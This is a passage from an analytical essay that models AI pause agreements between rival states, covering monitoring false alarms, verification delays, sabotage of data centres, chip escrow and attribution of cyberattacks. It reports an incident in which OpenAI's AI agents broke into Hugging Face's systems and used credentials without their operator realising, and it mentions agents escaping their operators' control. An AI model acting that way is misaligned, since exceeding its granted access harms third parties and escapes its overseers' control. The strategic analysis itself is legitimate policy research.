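The running example's error rate is far outside this range. A 5% chance of a false alarm each quarter becomes a 46% chance of at least one over a three-year pause if only one state is watched, and 71% if each state watches the other. To keep φ below 16% with two watchers, each watcher's false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.7% a quarter.

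Raising the threshold for an alarm doesn't easily solve this. In the repeated game, the strictest test gave the best payoff, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 7% a quarter. But over a 12-month window it would catch only about 25% of breakouts, too few to deter them even if it never raised a false alarm.

The extension is simple, and some of its assumptions matter more than others:

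- It applies the same φ at every review date, although a false finding is less likely when little of the pause remains. This makes the later dates too pessimistic.
- It ignores false findings about an honest state whose rival is cheating. These would sometimes restart the race and spoil the rival's breakout, so leaving them out makes cheating look slightly too attractive.
- It assumes that both states race after any public finding, as under the trigger strategies described earlier, and never negotiate their way out.
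- It holds φ fixed however much monitoring the states buy. This is probably too optimistic, because monitors who look harder will also make more mistakes.

The last assumption can be relaxed. Suppose true findings about a cheat arrive r times as fast as false findings about an honest state, and monitors watch both states for 36 months. The chance of getting through the pause without a false finding is then e^(−72m/r). At the start, when the window is 12 months, deterrence requires

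12m ≥ 0.383 + 72m/r.

With r = 10, the likelihood ratio in the running example, m would have to be at least 0.080 to deter a breakout. But that much monitoring would produce so many false findings that the states would accept an m of at most 0.031, which is too low to deter. An agreement can start only if r is at least about 19, so in this version the evidence has to be nearly twice as discriminating as the example assumes.

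An honest pause can also end without a false finding, and any return to racing that neither side provoked by cheating lowers C in the same way. If the 50% chance that Plan A's deal fails within ten years were spread evenly, it would come to about 19% over three years, which is above the 16% limit. Some of those failures would be milder than a full race, so the comparison is rough.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to Plan A's claim that its verification would need no trust, because the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. The objection bears directly on φ, because a dispute over any of these could turn an innocent anomaly into a finding that only one government believes.

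### Checking before responding

A watcher could reduce φ by confirming each finding before it acts. Gan notes that a 1989 American assessment of the START nuclear treaty separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Each task takes up part of the window.

In the model, a two-month check has the same effect as taking two months to restart. If the check removed every false finding, the agreement could hold until month 10.9. With φ at 10%, it could hold only until about month 8 if the parties acted at once, so the check is worth the delay. It is not worthwhile when φ is below about 7%, because the lost time then does more harm than the errors it prevents. A one-month check is worthwhile down to about 4%.

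A slow check that only partly resolves the doubt may be worse than acting without one. If two months of investigation only reduced φ from 10% to 5%, the agreement could hold until about month 6, two months less than if the states had acted at once. A one-month check that reduced φ by the same amount would extend the agreement to about month 10. Speed therefore matters a lot, and states could investigate faster by agreeing in advance which sites inspectors may visit and what would settle the question. The sealed two-quarter review that saved money in the repeated game would take up half of the window at the start, when the window is 12 months long, and would take longer than the whole window by month 24.

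### What a strike could add

MAIM's supporters would respond to a finding with sabotage, which could help even when the finding comes late. If the watcher needs two months to restart its own project, a finding that arrives with one month left is too late for a restart alone, but a strike that stopped the rival's project for two months would give the watcher time to catch up. Attacks might plausibly cause a delay that long. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report according to which relatively cheap sabotage could disable top AI data centres for months. To stop a secret project, however, the watcher would also need to know where it was, which a finding might not reveal.

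How much a strike helps depends on the damage a mistaken one does. The next table assumes that φ is 10%, restarting takes two months, a strike always gains those two months, and a cheat that gets caught ends up with 1.0 whatever the response. The losses from strikes are the invented damage figures from the earlier comparison of attacks, averaged over attacker and target.

| Response to a finding | Average loss to each state if the finding was false | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
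|---|---|---|
| **Restart the race** | 1.5 | About 1 |
| **Open cyberattack, and the pause survives** | 0.8 | About 13 |
| **Open cyberattack, then a race** | 2.3 | About 1 |
| **Missile strike, and the pause survives** | 2.0 | About 4 |
| **Missile strike, then a race** | 3.5 | Cannot start |

A mistaken but limited cyberattack would be a much smaller error than an unnecessary race, provided both governments let the matter end there. If the attack also destroyed the agreement, the time it gained would be worth nothing. A missile strike on an innocent state would be very unlikely to leave a pause intact, and the threat of one is hard to believe anyway. So the case for sabotage again depends on the victim of a mistaken attack accepting it and continuing the pause.

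A strike on data centres can also set back a rival's research. In Gan's model, destroying half of the follower's computing power returns its research capacity to its level six months earlier. At month 24 that would lengthen the window from 5.74 months to 7.10, just above the critical value. But the strike would have the same effect if the follower had never cheated. As the pause goes on, the leader therefore gains a reason to destroy chips that its rival has used only for permitted work, even without an alarm.

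The states could remove this motive by agreeing to stop adding chips. Plan A instead allows computing power to grow, because extra chips would let developers use safer but less efficient methods. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls the growing stock "dry tinder" that would make any later race faster. The proposed remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal failed, neither could defend its sites from the other, so each would wreck its own machines before leaving. Both would then go back to smaller reserves of chips agreed in advance.

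This plan offers some of the benefits of a strike without requiring anyone to bomb a rival. It also makes the response to a finding less dangerous, since a race that starts with fewer chips would be slower. But a false finding would cost both countries an enormous investment, and each would have to destroy its machines during a crisis without being sure that the other was doing the same. The author chose sites close to the rival, reasoning that more distant ones would be more likely to start a war over who kept them, or to be left standing.

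### Can a leader reassure a rival?

A follower may face a similar temptation. If it expects to be at the leader's mercy once the leader finishes, it may prefer to fight now, even if the leader has broken no promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could reduce that danger. It defines restraint as a credible commitment not to threaten another country's survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. In the running example, restraint instead means not building superintelligence at all.

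Patell and Guest give two reasons why a promise made today might not be believed. First, superintelligence would change a state's incentives to keep its promise. The threat of sanctions or a damaged reputation restrains an ordinary power, but might matter little to a state that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Second, the state's leaders could be replaced, or could become more aggressive once domination was within reach.

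Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't work well here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a peaceful United States would gain 10 by avoiding a preventive war. An aggressive one would gain the same 10, plus 50 from dominating its rivals later. It would pay anything the peaceful one would, so a rival would learn nothing from the payment. A useful signal has to impose a larger loss on the state if it later breaks its promise.

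An escrow arrangement would do this. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, agreeing to lose them if it attacked. Plan A's data centres in Mongolia would work similarly. Patell and Guest see two main weaknesses. The loss might barely affect an economy transformed by AI, and a state with overwhelming power might take the chips back. That state would still have to seize the chips and attack its rival at the same moment, which is harder than only attacking.

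More ambitiously, the United States could try to build AI systems that were unable to help with such an attack, or that would always refuse. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. The rival would also need proof that no other system was hidden, so the guarantee would depend on the same unreliable monitoring that caused the problem. Even an AI that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons.

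Other measures are available sooner, such as giving Congress more control over first strikes or writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how US AI systems should behave. Patell and Guest expect each of these to be weak alone but hope that several together would be convincing. They conclude that restraint is very hard to demonstrate if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, and much easier if rivals have realistic doubts about that.

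A rival is easier to reassure if it doubts that AI can give one country overwhelming power or that the United States will get there first. Suppose it would start a preventive war if it saw more than a 20% chance of being crushed. If it is certain of both claims, Washington has to persuade it that the chance of that power being used against it is below 20%. If it gives each claim only a 50% chance, Washington only has to persuade it that this chance is below 80%. A partly convincing promise could then be enough, and it might need to hold for only a few years if the rival expects to catch up.

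Reassurance has limits as a complement to sabotage deterrence. Promises about how the leader would use superintelligence do not reassure a rival that fears the leader will lose control of it. They also weaken the threat that is supposed to keep the leader from advancing. In Gan's game, a state responds to a breakout because a race is worth 1.0 to it and being overtaken is worth only 0.6. If the leader's promises raised the value of being overtaken above 1.0, the follower would have no reason to respond, and the leader could advance without fearing a response.

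## Working out who carried out the sabotage

The earlier calculations assumed that a state knows when a rival has sabotaged its AI project. In practice, it might see only that a training run failed. The cause could be a software bug, an attack by the rival or another country, or an AI agent that had escaped its operator's control.

This uncertainty protects a saboteur from retaliation, which makes sabotage a less risky way to hold back a rival. But it also weakens the threat, because a state that blames a setback on bad luck doesn't learn that others will punish it for racing. A state may also mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate against a rival that has done nothing.

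### Sabotage that passes for bad luck

Stuxnet shows how long a victim can overlook sabotage. According to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), the worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz site malfunction for more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or saboteurs inside the country. European security researchers eventually discovered the worm, which was infecting computers around the world but did damage only under conditions specific to Natanz.

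Iran could not retaliate for an attack it did not know about, but it could not take the attack as a warning either. A state that blames faulty parts will replace them and carry on. Barnett and Scher list other precedents for sabotaging AI projects, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. All these attacks hit programmes that were already under way. They show that sabotage can enforce restraint, but they are poor evidence that the threat of sabotage would stop a programme from starting.

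The running example shows both effects of secrecy. These calculations are new and use the invented figures for an open cyberattack, in which the watcher loses 0.6 by attacking and needs to be 45% sure of an advance before it does. Suppose 0.5 of that loss comes from the target's retaliation. If the target works out who attacked it only a third of the time, the watcher's average loss falls to about 0.27, and it needs to be only 20% sure. The threat is then easier to believe, but the watcher will attack on weaker evidence and hit innocent projects more often.

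The same attack reduced the target's payoff from advancing, relative to restraint, by 0.77, slightly more than the 0.7 needed to deter it. A target that mistakes some sabotage for accidents will underestimate this loss, because accidents could also have hit a permitted project. If it learned about the threat only from experience, it would have to recognise at least 91% of successful attacks as sabotage to be deterred. The saboteur could privately tell the target who carried out the attack and why, but the target would then know whom to retaliate against.

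### A model with several suspects

The basic inspection game has only one suspect, but Baliga and colleagues' model has one defender and n possible attackers. For AI sabotage, the defender is the state whose project might be hit, and the possible attackers are the states that might hit it.

1. With probability γ, one attacker, picked at random, gets an opportunity to attack. Otherwise nobody does.
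2. That attacker decides whether to attack. An attack gains it x, an amount that only it knows.
3. The defender receives a signal, which stands for all its evidence about whether there was an attack and who was behind it. One possible signal is the *null signal*, which means that everything looks normal.
4. The defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. Retaliation costs an attacker 1. The defender gains y if it hits the guilty party and gets y − 1, which is a loss, if it hits an innocent one. Only the defender knows y, which is between 0 and 1.

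An attack also costs the defender more than it can recover by retaliating, so it would always rather prevent one. It can make three kinds of error:

- **False alarm:** the defender perceives an attack when there was none. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The hackers were in fact working for the Michigan Democratic Party, which had hired them to simulate a Russian attack.
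- **Detection failure:** the defender gets the null signal after a real attack, as Iran did with Stuxnet.
- **Misidentification:** the defender blames the wrong attacker. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, hackers took sensitive data from its military networks. Investigators traced the attacks to Abu Dhabi and blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

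Both sides follow cutoff rules. Attacker i attacks if its gain is greater than the extra risk of retaliation that the attack brings:

xᵢ > Σₛ (πᵢˢ − π₀ˢ) rᵢˢ.

Here πᵢˢ is the chance of signal s if attacker i strikes, π₀ˢ is the chance of that signal if nobody strikes, and rᵢˢ is the chance that the defender retaliates against i after seeing the signal. With one attacker and one kind of alarm, the right side is (d − a)r, so the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate matters here as it did for punishing a secret advance.

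The defender retaliates against attacker i if

yᵢ > 1 − βᵢˢ,

where βᵢˢ is the probability that i is guilty, given the signal. A defender with y = 0.25 therefore has to be more than 75% sure. If pᵢ is the share of its opportunities that attacker i uses, the probability of guilt is

βᵢˢ = γpᵢπᵢˢ / [nπ₀ˢ + γ Σⱼ pⱼ(πⱼˢ − π₀ˢ)].

The numerator is how often attacker i causes this signal, and the denominator is how often the signal occurs for any reason, including accidents.

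Suppose, with invented numbers, that each quarter one of two rivals, equally likely to be either, gets an opportunity to sabotage a training run and uses it 20% of the time. An attack wrecks the run half the time, and accidents wreck 10% of runs in quarters without an attack. When a run fails, the chance that a given rival did it is 0.05/0.18, or about 28%, and the chance of an accident is about 44%. A government that always blamed the same rival would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

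### How one suspect gives cover to another

Accidents aside, if the evidence doesn't help identify which of two rivals attacked, the defender can judge only by how often each one attacks. If both attack equally often, each is equally likely to be responsible. If the first rival doubles its attacks, the probability that the second was responsible falls from a half to a third. The defender is then less likely to retaliate against the second rival after any given attack, so the second rival attacks more too.

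For example, suppose that the defender detects every attack and that x and y are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance of retaliation against a suspect then equals its share of the suspicion. At first each rival attacks when it stands to gain more than 0.5, and so uses half its opportunities. Then the first rival becomes so hostile that it uses all of them. The second rival's share of the suspicion falls to a third, and it starts using two thirds of its opportunities. Its share of the suspicion then rises again, and it settles at 62% of its opportunities and 38% of the suspicion. The second rival attacks more than before, although neither its motives nor the defender's evidence has changed.

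Baliga and colleagues prove that their model has only one equilibrium, so it can't have both a peaceful equilibrium and one in which everyone hides behind everyone else. This is because suspicion depends on how active the suspects are relative to each other. If two equally active attackers both double their attacks, each still bears half the suspicion and faces as much retaliation as before. More generally, if there were two equilibria, the attacker whose attacks rose by the largest proportion from one to the other would be more suspect after every signal and would face more retaliation. It would therefore attack less, which contradicts the assumption that its attacks rose.

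An attacker can also frame another suspect. In an extension of the model, the best suspects to imitate are aggressive ones and those whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. American officials say that Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga warns that anyone who wanted a war between the United States and China would have reason to make a hack look Chinese. Under MAIM, when a leading AI project fails, its main rival is the obvious suspect, so a third country could sabotage either one and let the victim blame the other.

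AI may make saboteurs easier or harder to identify. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that AI can sift through far more evidence than people can. But it adds that attackers may all use similar AI tools, or have AI copy another attacker's style. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, which could encourage attackers and increase the risk of escalation between great powers. They are writing about attacks on power grids and water systems, but the same difficulty applies to the sabotage they want states to threaten.

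### When better evidence weakens deterrence

In Baliga and colleagues' model, deterrence means discouraging the attack itself, which here is the sabotage. Some improvements in the defender's evidence always help:

- Fewer false alarms make every remaining signal more convincing. In the example with accidents, halving the accident rate to 5% raises each rival's share of the suspicion from 28% to 36%.
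- Detecting more attacks helps if the defender correctly identifies the culprits in the newly detected ones.
- It also helps if the defender gets better at detecting attacks of every kind and no worse at telling who made them.
- More surprisingly, the defender is better off missing an attack than detecting it without being sure enough to punish the culprit. The ambiguous evidence from such attacks makes it harder to blame anyone else when similar evidence turns up.

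Other improvements can backfire. Suppose the United States finds a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. The table gives Baliga and colleagues' figures for this case.

| | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| **An attack leaves proof** | Never | 25% |
| **An attack leaves uncertain evidence** | 75% | 50% |
| **An attack leaves no evidence** | 25% | 25% |
| **Uncertain evidence appears without an attack** | 25% | 25% |
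| **Retaliation after proof** | – | 100% |
| **Retaliation after uncertain evidence** | 67% | 33% |
| **Share of opportunities North Korea uses** | 25% | 33% |

When investigators find suspicious activity without the snippet, they now think it more likely to be a false alarm, because a real North Korean attack might well have contained the snippet. The United States therefore becomes more reluctant to act on uncertain evidence. Proof turns up too rarely to make up for this, so North Korea attacks more often.

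In another example, Iran could be attacked by Israel or Saudi Arabia, and it retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who did it. It misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, look Israeli or leave clear proof of Saudi guilt. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran is 76% sure that Israel did it, so it retaliates. Then Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but these look Saudi. Iran is no longer sure enough that an attack that looks Saudi is Saudi, so it stops retaliating for such attacks, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. Some of those attacks look Israeli, so Iran is no longer sure enough to punish Israel either. Israel then also attacks whenever it can, and Iran never retaliates.

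Deterrence collapses completely here partly because Iran was already barely above its threshold. The setbacks also occur only if the attackers know that the evidence has changed, since a defender that improves its evidence in secret can only gain. But an AI power should still be cautious about installing sensors that detect more breakdowns without helping to explain them.

### Promising a response in advance

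A government can partly commit itself to a response by adopting a doctrine that its commanders must follow, or by giving them authority to act without asking. Baliga and colleagues find that the best commitment makes every suspect attack less often, though it doesn't involve retaliating more after every signal. In their example, the evidence can be strong, weak or absent, and weak evidence is equally likely whether or not there was an attack. Commitment raises the defender's rate of retaliation from 50% to 75% after strong evidence and lowers it from 50% to zero after weak evidence. The firmer threat prevents more attacks, so weak evidence becomes more likely to be a false alarm.

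For AI projects, this favours promising a firm response to solid forensic evidence and none to an unexplained breakdown. It counts against proposals to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack from their territory, because an attack's apparent location is often weak evidence of who ordered it. Baliga and colleagues also advise aiming threats at the suspects that threats can influence most, who may not be the most aggressive.

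Having a milder way to retaliate can also weaken deterrence. A defender that is unsure who attacked will be tempted to use the mild response where it would otherwise use a harsh one, and attackers will expect that. In Baliga and colleagues' model, adding a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but they acknowledge that the model leaves out some dangers, such as making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

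### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, somebody broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the intruder had spread through its systems over a weekend. This was evidently 11–12 July, since the outside review described in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covered 7–13 July. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were. It suggested the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open model.

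Neither guess was right. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from a talk by OpenAI. On 16 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI too. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that had come up in an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July, about nine days after the attack.

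Hugging Face had detected the attack but could not identify the attacker, while OpenAI had not recognised that its own agents were attacking. A government in OpenAI's position could have denied responsibility in good faith and been wrong. The case was solved because the two companies compared what they knew and OpenAI then admitted responsibility. A rival state would have much less reason to make that admission. One incident cannot show how long attribution usually takes, but this one suggests that a victim should wait before retaliating. Nine days is short compared with the months-long response windows in Gan's model, and waiting does little harm once the victim has stopped the attack.

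Attacks like this one also fall outside Baliga and colleagues' model, in which every attacker chooses to attack. A threat of retaliation cannot deter an attack that nobody intended, although it may persuade developers to contain their agents better. Stray agents could also embolden states that attack on purpose, because they would take a share of the blame for every unexplained attack, as the hostile first rival does in the example with two suspects.

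### How well the model fits AI sabotage

The model assumes that retaliation is worthwhile if the defender knows who attacked. Baliga and colleagues justify this by pointing out that retaliation can disrupt an attack in progress, build a reputation or satisfy a desire for revenge. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the danger of escalation may outweigh these benefits. If y is negative, the defender never retaliates, so better attribution does nothing to deter sabotage.

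In the model, all sabotage is also something to prevent, whereas MAIM relies on states being willing to carry it out. Better attribution would protect states that are holding back, but it would also expose a watcher that sabotaged a real secret advance, and so raise b, the damage the watcher expects in return. To discourage only sabotage of states that are holding back, states would have to retaliate only when the victim had been keeping its word. They would need evidence of the victim's conduct as well as the attacker's identity.

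Finally, the model separates attackers from the defender, but under MAIM each state is both. Baliga and colleagues suggest what might happen if each state could do both. State B attacks state A, which wrongly blames state C and retaliates against it. If C works out that A was responsible, it may strike back, and the conflict spreads. If C can't tell who hit it, the conflict may stop there, so poor attribution could sometimes prevent escalation.

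### How mistaken retaliation starts and stops

If the conflict spreads, a single error can keep two peaceful states fighting for a long time. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models two groups that take turns to act, with a new leader each time. A leader sees only whether the other side's last move looked peaceful or hostile. A peaceful move looks hostile with probability π, while a hostile move always looks hostile. With probability μ₀, the other group is aggressive by nature and will never make a peaceful move. Ordinary groups prefer to match the other side's move.

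One misreading is enough to start a spiral. The leader who misreads a peaceful move responds with a hostile one, the other side sees real hostility and responds in kind, and later leaders don't know how it began. After t periods, a leader who sees hostility puts the chance that the other group is aggressive by nature at

μₜ = μ₀ / [μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − (1 − π)ᵗ)].

The term 1 − (1 − π)ᵗ is the chance that at least one misreading has occurred by time t. As this chance grows, hostility becomes weaker evidence of an aggressive rival. Eventually μₜ falls low enough that a peaceful move is worth trying. If the other group is not aggressive by nature, peace returns until the next misreading.

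A new example uses the trust-dilemma version of Gan's payoffs, with a misreading rate of 5% per quarter and a 20% prior chance that the rival is aggressive. A leader will try a peaceful move if it puts the chance that the rival is aggressive below about 70%. Hostility in the first quarter raises that estimate from 20% to 83%, but hostility in the second would raise it only to 72%, and hostility in the third only to 64%. A spiral therefore lasts at most three quarters. Two peaceful states would spend about 10% of their time in conflict.

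Better information makes conflicts rarer but longer. If the misreading rate falls to 1%, hostility is more convincing evidence of an aggressive rival, so leaders may wait 11 quarters before trying peace again. The share of time spent in conflict falls only to about 6%, and it stays at about 5% even as misreadings become extremely rare. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that some loss always remains as the misreading rate approaches zero, unless the prior suspicion also disappears.

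The spiral lasts because neither side knows who started it. If a group learned that the other side had misread one of the group's peaceful moves, it would realise that the hostility since then didn't mean its rival was aggressive, and it would make peace at once. Investigators who could show that the first "attack" was an accident might therefore end a conflict early. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that spirals still end if each side remembers a fixed number of past signals or grievances.

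The paper uses Colombia as an example. After a Liberal leader was murdered in 1948, Conservatives saw the riots in Bogotá as a Liberal move against them, and civil war followed. A power-sharing agreement in 1957, led partly by hardliners, brought lasting peace. This fits the model, but wars also end because one side is losing or both are exhausted, and we can't tell from this example which explanation is right.

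The hopeful part of the result also depends on the game being a trust dilemma. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of the running example, Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model predicts only permanent conflict, because each leader acts only once and so later punishment can't deter them. Even in a trust dilemma, AI rivals might not have time to recover from a conflict. One that lasted 11 quarters would take 33 months, while the longest response window in Gan's main example is 12 months, so one side could win the race before either tried to make peace.
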